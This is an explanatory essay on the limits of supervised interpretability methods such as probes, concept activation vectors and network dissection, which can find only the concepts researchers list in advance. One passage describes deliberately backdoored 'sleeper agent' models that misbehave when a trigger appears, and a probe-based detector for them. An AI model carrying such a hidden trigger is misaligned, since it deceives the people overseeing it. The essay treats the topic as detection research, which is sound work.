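# Supervised concept methods in interpretability and the concepts they cannot find

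## Two ways to look inside a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to fit data, and no engineer decides what each one should stand for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They often use a supervised method, in which they choose a concept that people already have a word for, label examples of it, and test whether the network's internal activity predicts the labels. Such a test can find only concepts that the researchers chose in advance, and it sometimes succeeds even though the network is computing something else.

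Sentiment, the difference between praise and complaint, is a typical concept to test for. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) looked for it in three sizes of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models. They fed the models film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative, and trained small classifiers to predict the labels from the models' internal activity. On SST-2, a standard set of single-sentence reviews, they trained on 6,920 sentences and tested on 1,821 others. Their best classifier used an early layer of the 8-billion-parameter model and got 96.05% of the test sentences right. When asked directly, that model got 93.4% right at best. The gap was wider for the smallest model, at 94.5% against 72.1%, so its internal activity contained much information about sentiment that its answers did not show.

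From that result, a researcher can tell that Llama encodes the difference between a good review and a bad one, but not what else it encodes about the same sentences, such as whether the writer is being sarcastic or writing for children. Her classifier could return only the two labels she gave it. Adding labels lets a classifier detect more concepts, but still only the labelled ones. Di Palma and colleagues also sorted a second set of texts into joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise, with up to 86.85% accuracy, but a bored or contemptuous sentence would still have been assigned to one of those six.

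### Layers, activations and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes a revised list to the next. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in that study, has 32 layers, and each list is 4,096 numbers long. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation. To get a single activation for a whole sentence, a researcher has to pool the lists of many tokens, and the pooling method affects the results. On the six emotions, Di Palma and colleagues got their best result by joining the average, the largest and the smallest value of each number across the tokens. Using the last token's list alone gave only 68.85%.

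An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space is a vector v, and the position of an activation h along it is a weighted sum, v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, so it picks out one direction and a cut-off along it. The probe gives the same reading for any two activations that differ only at right angles to that direction, however far apart they are.

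A network encodes a variable if a researcher can read it from the activations, and uses the variable if changing it there changes the output as predicted. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested whether two older model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, encode and use sentiment. They estimated a sentiment direction from simple made-up film reviews. Then they took pairs of real review phrases with opposite sentiment, ran the model on one phrase, and replaced only the activations' component along the sentiment direction with the value from the other. With the best direction they found, this reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of the pairs, against 0.6% for a random direction. When they removed the sentiment direction altogether, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. These models encoded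 sentiment and used it, though perhaps not only along that one direction.

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much a single direction leaves out. They had a language model write up 221 neutral events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader, giving 3,536 texts. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time. The formal complaint mentions "unnecessary delays for the patrons", while the version for children says that people had to wait longer. For each matched pair, they subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive one, then averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference on events held back for testing pointed nearly the same way as this shared direction, with a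 median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 would mean identical directions.

For individual pairs, however, most of the difference between the two texts lay outside the shared sentiment direction. In one of the Llama analyses, that direction accounted for 0.188 of the squared length of the difference. By Pythagoras, this leaves about 0.81 of the squared length, and so about 0.90 of the length. Across all three models, between 83% and 91% of the length remained after Du and colleagues removed the sentiment direction.

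Much of that remainder may just be the different wording of the two texts, but some of it has structure. Du and colleagues could predict both tone and audience from it more accurately than with shuffled labels. When they pushed Llama's activations along the part of the remainder associated with a given tone, the altered output won 92.8% of blind comparisons for that tone and kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases. A probe for positive versus negative sentiment would not have detected any of this. However, they found tone and audience because they had put both on a list of their own, and they had no labels for whatever else the remainder holds.

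### Starting from concepts and starting from components

A concept-first study of a neural network begins with a role, such as carrying sentiment, and looks for the components that fill it. A component-first study begins with the components, which may be single units or directions that an algorithm has picked out of the activations, and tries to determine what each one does. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) draws a closely related contrast between concepts that go into a method and concepts that come out of it. The question "Does this text mention dogs?" already contains its concept, while a method for predicting whether readers click on a headline may have to find the relevant concepts. The paper adds that an unknown concept, in this sense, can be a familiar one. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not have guessed that it predicts clicks.

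Supervised analysis needs labels, so it nearly always starts from concepts. Unsupervised analysis looks for structure in the activations without labels, and it usually starts from components. The best-known example is sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. But an unsupervised method can also start from a concept. Tigges and colleagues tried a clustering algorithm that used no labels, and it found much the same sentiment direction as their supervised methods. It did so because their choice of examples had already introduced the concept. They gave it activations for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, which differed in little besides sentiment.

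Probing finds only concepts that somebody is already looking for. This is easy to forget when a probe scores 96%, because accuracy measures how well the probe recovers the labels, not how much of the activation the labels cover. Component-first work avoids this limit, but the components come without names, so somebody has to work out what each one does.

People often illustrate this difficulty with a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Since the 1960s, social scientists have used the joke to describe researchers' bias towards searching where it is easy. In interpretability, the easy place to search is among the concepts that people can name and have the resources to label. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of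 information that stays identifiable across contexts. They allow that some concepts inside a network may have no natural description in human language, and note that most research concentrates on the ones that people readily understand.

The comparison with the drunk under the streetlight is a little unfair to the researcher, because the drunk knows that his keys are in the park. Someone who probes for sentiment doesn't know whether the network contains anything important that her probe would miss. What she finds may be real, but she would be wrong to assume that her search covered the whole network.

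### Three separate failures

The simplest way for a concept-first study to miss a concept is for nobody to have labelled it. Refining the probes for other concepts would not reveal it. For example, anyone who tested Llama only for whether text was positive or negative could not have found tone or audience.

A probe can also succeed when the network did not compute the concept or does not use it. Words like "awful" and "wonderful" settle the sentiment of many reviews, and an early layer may still carry much of the information about which words were in the input. A probe at that layer may be inferring the sentiment from those words itself. The 96% accuracy that Di Palma and colleagues reported came from layer 3, and accuracy alone cannot rule this out. Barez and colleagues point out that even a variable the network has computed may be left over from earlier processing and unused by anything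 later. In these cases the researcher makes a false claim about the network, whereas if she misses a concept, her claims can all be true but incomplete. Baselines and interventions can expose the false claim, but they will not find the missing concept. The interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia established that those models use a sentiment direction, but did not show what else they use.

Sometimes the network computes and uses a variable that is closely related to the labeled concept but not identical to it. For example, in "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" is negative on its own but part of a reassuring phrase. Tigges and colleagues compared where the negated word fell along the sentiment direction in the first and tenth layers of the smallest GPT-2, using 27 examples of negation. The word changed sides between those layers in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how the team estimated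 the direction. Early in the network, the direction tracked the word's ordinary connotation, and later it tracked something closer to the sentiment of the phrase. These two variables would mostly agree on reviews without negation, so a probe trained on such reviews could score well by tracking either one, and the researcher would call both of them sentiment. She would learn the difference only from inputs on which the two variables disagree, or from an intervention whose result did not match her prediction.

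### When a missing concept matters

The missing concept is probably the most worrying of these failures for safety. A test for labelled properties will not find a property that nobody thought to label, and some of a new model's dangerous properties may be ones that nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest that discovery methods may serve safety better than methods that require a list of concepts in advance. Behavioural tests have the same weakness. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard evaluations cover only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind, and miss unexpected changes between model versions.

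During training, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a method that turns activations into written descriptions without anyone needing to know beforehand what the activations encode. In the Russian case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a native Russian speaker. This led the team to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English and paired with replies still in the original language.

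A probe for the user's first language would not have been hard to build, but nobody had a reason to build one. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress, so the faulty training data are stronger evidence. The problem was also easier to investigate than one with no visible symptom, because anyone could see the strange replies and only their cause was hidden.

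Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares pairs of openly released models to find internal components that one model has and the other lacks, without starting from a symptom. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a component that governs refusals over copyright. When they amplified it, the model treated the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. Few people would have written a test for that behavior. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a component that governs pro-government censorship. When they suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Anthropic presents this second component as an "unknown unknown", which seems generous, because the team had chosen that pair of models after reports that another Chinese model refused such topics. A practical drawback is that one comparison can flag thousands of components, and only a small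 fraction of them may matter.

These limitations matter little when the target is known in advance and the only task is to detect it. Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in publicly used versions of its Gemini models. A probe reads activations that the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe which passes only its doubtful cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Such a probe doesn't need to discover new concepts. It also matters little whether Gemini uses the information the probe detects, as long as that information still accompanies attacks once the system is in service.

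Barez and colleagues make the same allowance for "sleeper agents", models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. One team built a detector for them from pairs of short exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes or no. The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. So a label need not describe its target closely. Still, the team knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, because researchers had put it there.

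## How probes, concept vectors and labelled images fix the list of possible findings

The detector for sleeper agents worked without any example of the trigger, but someone still had to write the questions and answers used to train it. In every supervised method, a person supplies the concepts at some step. Probes, concept activation vectors and dissection differ in where that step comes and in how a missing concept goes unnoticed.

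### Probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure formally. A researcher takes a trained network and picks a layer. She chooses a property z, such as whether a word is a noun, and collects inputs together with their labels, which come from human annotators or from a rule. She runs each input through the network without changing its weights and stores the activation h. Then she trains a classifier on some of the stored activations and scores it on the rest. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe usually has the form

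p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training finds the weights w and offset b that make the labels most probable. With K labels, training fits a weight vector wₖ and an offset bₖ for each, and the probe returns the label with the largest wₖ·h + bₖ.

The researcher fixes the list of concepts when labelling the inputs, before looking at any activations. An input that fits none of the K labels still receives one of them, as in the example of the bored sentence and the six emotions, because the probe's probabilities for the K labels always add up to 1.

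Training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between an activation h and a single property z, which is how much the activation reveals about that property. Belinkov adds that, in practice, researchers mostly probe for properties that existing datasets already label, often only in English, and favour properties they already expect to matter for the network's task.

### Concept activation vectors

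*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that is less constrained by existing datasets, because its user defines a concept by collecting examples. Suppose she wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. She gathers photos of striped things and random photos, runs both sets through the network up to some layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

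So far this is a linear probe. The next stage, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether the network's output responds to that direction. Let F be the part of the network that turns the layer's activation h into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to stripes, for one image x, is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [F(h + εv) − F(h)] / ε = ∇F(h)·v.

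If S(x) is positive, a tiny step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this happens. A TCAV score of 0.9 means the step would raise the zebra score for 90% of them, by a large or small amount.

Even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photos each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" initially scored high for zebras, but the test removed it. The test can reject a false finding about a concept on the list but cannot add a concept to it.

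TCAV can still surprise its user about how a listed concept relates to a class. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more common at grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted to tell the network to give that sign less weight. But Kim and colleagues tested only signs that doctors already use in diagnosis. If the network had also relied on a retinal feature that no doctor looks for, TCAV would have had no vector for it.

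The team also tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They printed captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were correct, and trained four networks on the results. To estimate how much each network relied on the picture, they measured its accuracy on photos without captions. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed those estimates closely. This is good evidence that TCAV can be used to compare two candidate concepts when researchers already know that the network relies on one or both of them.

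A direction can also represent more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked photos of stripes along a direction learned from photos of chief executives, the top three showed pinstripes. The direction had apparently encoded suits or ties, so a network that responded only to suit fabric might have looked sensitive to "CEO".

### Network Dissection

Unlike most supervised methods, dissection starts from the network's components. It tries to name each unit in turn, but it takes the names from a list. In the original version, the list came from Broden, a labelled image set that Bau, Zhou and colleagues built by merging five existing collections (*Network Dissection*, 2017). Broden has labels for 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

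The team required each concept on the list to correspond to an English word and have at least 10 sample images. They excluded 29 words that they thought too general. They also ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", so a unit that responded only to the left side of objects could not have received an accurate label.

The units belong to convolutional networks, in which each unit scans the whole image and produces a map of its responses. For unit k, Bau and colleagues set a threshold Tₖ that the response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold, Mₖ(x). Then they compare it with the region Lc(x) that carries the label for concept c, using intersection over union:

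IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ Lc(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ Lc(x)|.

The sums run over the images with labels of the relevant type. A value of 1 means the two regions coincide everywhere. The unit receives the label with the highest value, and counts as a detector for that concept if the value is above 0.04.

That cut-off looks very low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues never explained it, and that even their best examples overlap with the concept by only about 30%. The cut-off is low partly because the unit's region covers only about 0.5% of positions. If a concept fills 10% of the image area, even a unit that responds nowhere else can score at most about 0.005 / 0.10 = 0.05. A unit with a low overlap can also be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020),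 which uses a later version of the method, reports a unit with an overlap of only 0.09 with airplanes. On a separate set of images, the unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The activation threshold also affects which concept best matches a unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. With a looser threshold, "brown" becomes the best match for both.

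Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right things to name. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise scenes, then randomly rotated the activations of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a similar network, it reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

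Both teams concluded that training had aligned individual units with human concepts to an unusual degree, and the result supports them. It also suggests how much dissection could miss in a network whose concepts are spread across many units. The rotated layer contained the same information as the original, but dissection found only a fifth as many concepts in it. A linear probe can pick out any direction, so it could still have found the missing concepts after the rotation.

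### Units that match nothing

Even without a rotation, many units match nothing on the list. In MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for what appears to be an AlexNet trained on scenes, 157 units (61%) match no listed concept. In MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, for a network that learned without human labels, 86% match none. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit even in ResNet, the network with the most matches.

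An unmatched unit may have no clear meaning or may contribute to a concept only as part of a group. Zhou and colleagues also mention concepts missing from Broden, such as "the corner of a room", and concepts finer than its labels. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would overlap so little with "chair" that it might not count as a detector.

Human descriptions help separate these cases. For the AlexNet trained on scenes, paid online raters wrote short phrases describing the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. Other raters then judged whether these phrases, and the labels from dissection, described most of the patches. The percentages below cover only units that people could describe.

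| Convolutional layer | Units people could describe | Human phrase accepted | Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, people could describe 194 units, about twice as many as the 99 that passed the cut-off on the results page, though the two figures may come from different stages of training. The first layer gives clearer evidence about the list. People found acceptable phrases for the units there, while dissection mostly failed, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden's limited range of colours and textures.

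Combining labels recovers some of what single labels miss. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searched for logical combinations of Broden concepts. Allowing up to ten concepts per explanation, instead of one, raised the average overlap with unit activations from 0.059 to 0.099. In a manual check of 128 units, 69% had learned a meaningful combination. Much of the units' behaviour remained unexplained, and the paper lists concepts missing from Broden as one possible cause.

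### How a missing concept gets the wrong name

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of units, writes dissection as a search for the best match within a fixed set C:

label(k) = arg max over c in C of IoU(k, c).

With the cut-off, the possible results are the members of C and "no match". Suppose a unit responds exactly where some unlisted concept c* appears. Its region Mₖ is then the region of c*, so its score for any listed concept c is the overlap between c* and c. Dissection therefore returns the listed concept that overlaps most with c*, if that overlap is above 0.04. More images would make the estimate more precise, but dissection still could not return c*.

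The other two methods work similarly. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes all three methods in one notation. The user specifies a concept c, then looks for a function of the activation that approximates it. A probe for c can score well by reading an unlisted concept c* that mostly agrees with c, as with the two variables along GPT-2's sentiment direction.

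Suppose the model's zebra score depends on a single direction u, so that ∇F(h) = αu with α positive. TCAV's sensitivity to a concept with vector v is then α(u·v), which is positive even when v is only slightly aligned with u. Since TCAV counts only signs, a concept barely related to the true one can receive a perfect score of 1. The significance test will not remove it if the slight alignment persists from run to run.

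An invented example shows how plausible a wrong label can look. Suppose a unit responds to glare, the bright reflection from any shiny surface, and nobody has labelled glare. The dataset has 1,000,000 image positions, so the unit's region covers 5,000. Of these, 500 fall outside the four concepts in the table.

| Listed concept | Labelled positions | Shared with the unit | Intersection over union |
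|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 30,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 / 33,000 = 0.061 |
| Car | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 / 24,000 = 0.042 |
| Window | 25,000 | 700 | 700 / 29,300 = 0.024 |
| Floor | 60,000 | 800 | 800 / 64,200 = 0.012 |

The method labels the unit a water detector. Its score of 0.061 is comparable to those of several tree detectors on MIT CSAIL's page, which score 0.05 or 0.06. The images that activate it most would probably include many sunlit lakes, so a quick look might seem to confirm the label. If the researcher deleted "water" from the list, the method would label the same unit a car detector, and if she also deleted "car", the unit would match nothing. Suppose someone then labelled glare, marking 6,000 positions of which the unit covered 4,500. The overlap would be 4,500 / 6,500, or 0.69, and the water label would look clearly wrong.

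Real cases are usually less clear. In AlexNet, network dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows. The human descriptions are not necessarily right, but people could use any English phrase, while dissection had to choose from a fixed list of labels.

### One network, two sets of labels

If the label depends on the list, changing the list should change the explanation of the same network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on a ResNet18 that classifies scenes. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once with Pascal (10,103 labelled images), both of which are parts of Broden.

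They used dissection to label 123 units with each dataset, and 60 of the units received very different labels. Unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The labels for unit 257 were "tent" and "bus", and those for unit 384 were "washer" and "bicycle". All six labels passed the 0.04 cut-off, and the two for unit 257 scored 0.042 and 0.279.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's concept from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. This counts against the possibility that the unit responds to several unrelated things and each dataset revealed a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the concepts differ because the datasets contain different mixes of images. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

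Concept activation vectors changed too. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common across the two datasets, the team learned a vector from each dataset and compared them. The average cosine was about 0.08, so the two vectors for a concept were, on average, nearly perpendicular. Yet both sets of vectors separated images with the concept from images without it fairly well. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups, so researchers should not treat either vector for, say, rocks as the network's own direction for rocks. The low cosine also does not prove that the network has two different concepts of a rock.

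A third, simpler method predicted the network's output from the labels of the objects in each image. With ADE20k, the explanation for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, it was plaything and road. Someone who saw only the Pascal explanation might conclude that the network had learned something bizarre, but the strange result may have come from the available labels.

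Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labelled images that resemble the network's training data. This would probably reduce the strangest results, but the labels may still not cover everything the network uses. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. The network may therefore be recognising bathrooms from something else, such as an overall layout that has no label.

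A longer list of concepts would improve coverage but make explanations somewhat harder for people to use. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in each image when explanations used 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when they used 32. Most participants did not want more than 32 concepts.

### Labels from an open vocabulary

Much of the work of adding concepts to the list is outlining each one in thousands of images. Bau and colleagues' 2020 version of dissection reduced this work by using a segmentation model, which marks the regions of an image automatically, to identify 1,825 concepts. People still had to label the model's training data.

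*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaces outlines with CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. The researcher records how strongly a unit responds to each image in a collection, then looks for the word whose CLIP scores across those images best follow the same pattern. To add a concept, the researcher only has to type a word. The method's code repository, *CLIP dissect*, includes word lists that appear, from their file names, to have 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 entries.

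This is a large practical improvement, though the procedure still picks the best match from a finite set. *CLIP-Dissect* counts a unit as interpretable if the match is close enough, and 69.7% of units in a ResNet-18 and 77.8% in a ResNet-50 pass this test. It concludes that the remaining 20–30% have no simple explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because a unit with a simple explanation would also fail if the right phrase were missing from the list or if CLIP matched it badly. The image collection limits the findings too, since the procedure cannot identify a pattern that never appears in the images, whatever phrases are on the list.

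MILAN, another method from 2022, composes a phrase for each new unit instead of choosing from a word list. It uses a captioning model trained on phrases that people wrote about the image regions where units respond most strongly. It could in principle produce "glare on wet surfaces" without anyone having listed glare, but it will tend to describe the kinds of things that its annotators noticed and wrote down.

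The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to Claude Opus 4.6 does something similar for language models, as in the example of the supposed native Russian speaker. Free-form descriptions can therefore go beyond any list, but they are still limited to concepts that the describing model can recognise and put into words. When it cannot do so, the model may still produce a fluent description of a similar concept. That error could be harder to spot than a wrong label from Broden, because a researcher can read Broden's whole list and see what is missing.

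## What a high probe score does and does not show

Even when a concept is on the researcher's list, a high probe score may not mean that the network computed that concept. A probe can reach 97% because it learned the task from its own training labels, because the answer is already present in the input, or because the labels correlate with something else in the activations. Each explanation needs a different test, and a probe that passes one test can still fail the others.

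### When the probe learns the task

A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough labels it can learn things that the network never computed. For example, a probe for part-of-speech tagging is trained to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that such a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb. It would then only need to identify the word from its activation.

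To find out how much a probe can achieve in this way, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, replaced the real tags with random ones. For each distinct word in a large collection of tagged English text, they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Walk" might become an adverb wherever it appeared. The network cannot have learned these tags, because they did not exist when it was trained, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

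selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. When they cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the probe still got 97.2% of the real tags but only 80.6% of the random ones, so the larger probe had far more capacity than the real task required.

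Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorised the answers, but doesn't show that it did. Selectivity can still change how a comparison looks. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. This may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more.

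That explanation also reveals a weakness in selectivity. Random tags depend on the word, and activations carry information about the word, so performance on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when it tested a new kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on random tags. The probe had the worst selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite ranking. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, such as sentiment.

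Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that roughly double the total each time. The full message has length

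L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations).

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels after training on the first i blocks. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, the probe soon predicts well and the message is short. A probe that has to memorise arbitrary pairs needs many examples, so its early predictions are poor and the message is long.

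The difference matters most at ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. There, a probe with two hidden layers got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. But the message for the real tags took 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random tags. One layer up, the messages took 96 and 515 kilobits. Without a probe, either message would take about 5,100 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with 10 probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

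Description length is therefore the more dependable measure of how easily a probe can learn a label from a layer, but it does not show why the label is easy to learn. Most English words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere they occur, so even a layer that ignores context will allow a fairly short description length. ELMo's short description length for part of speech is thus due at least as much to English as to ELMo.

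### What "encodes" can mean

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole attempt to separate what the probe learned from what the activations encode. They start from the mutual information between a target T and activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the target and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. Processing data cannot add information about a target. Since the network computes R from the sentence S, it follows that I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very likely when activations are long lists of precise numbers. Then someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the activations, and the two quantities are equal.

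On this definition, a network's activations encode all the information about a sentence's grammar that the sentence itself contains. The sentence's letters do too, and so would a network with random weights, as long as it gave different sentences different activations. A probe's prediction loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. This definition therefore implies that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, which is the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's advice.

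Pimentel and colleagues did this for Google's language model BERT in 11 languages. For comparison, they trained similar probes on fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. It did better in all 11 on grammatical relations between words, but by 12% at most. In several languages its estimated advantage on parts of speech was negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. With limited training data, the probes extracted some information less easily from BERT than from fastText. Even this experiment partly measured ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues say the field needs to define.

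Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They fix a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, and write

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though it does not increase the mutual information. Similarly, a network can make a variable usable that was hard to extract from its input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes the reverse case, in which activations contain a great deal of information about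 a target, but in a form so nonlinear that a linear predictor can use little of it.

I think this is the right reply to Pimentel and colleagues, though it has a cost.

Under this definition, information is encoded only relative to a type of probe, so the claim that layer 3 encodes sentiment is incomplete unless it specifies the probe. A linear probe is a reasonable default, partly because a network's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums. The definition also suggests testing whether a probe does better with the activations than with a simpler baseline, which is fairer than testing only whether it succeeds. *Conditional probing* (2021) does this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then comparing the two.

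### When the input gives the answer away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, which the researcher has to specify. The ceiling is the score that it could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

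normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For numerical targets, Garg measures all three with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The target depends partly on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells, and partly on sequencing depth, roughly the amount of data collected from each cell. In one dataset, depth alone gives a floor of 0.60, the ceiling is 0.97, and a probe on scGPT scores 0.81. The normalised score is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60), or about 0.57. In another dataset, the probe's raw score is only 0.57, but the floor is 0.13 and the ceiling is 0.97, so the normalised score is 0.44 / 0.84, or about 0.52. Although the raw scores differ greatly, the probe covers a similar share of the range from floor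 to ceiling in both datasets.

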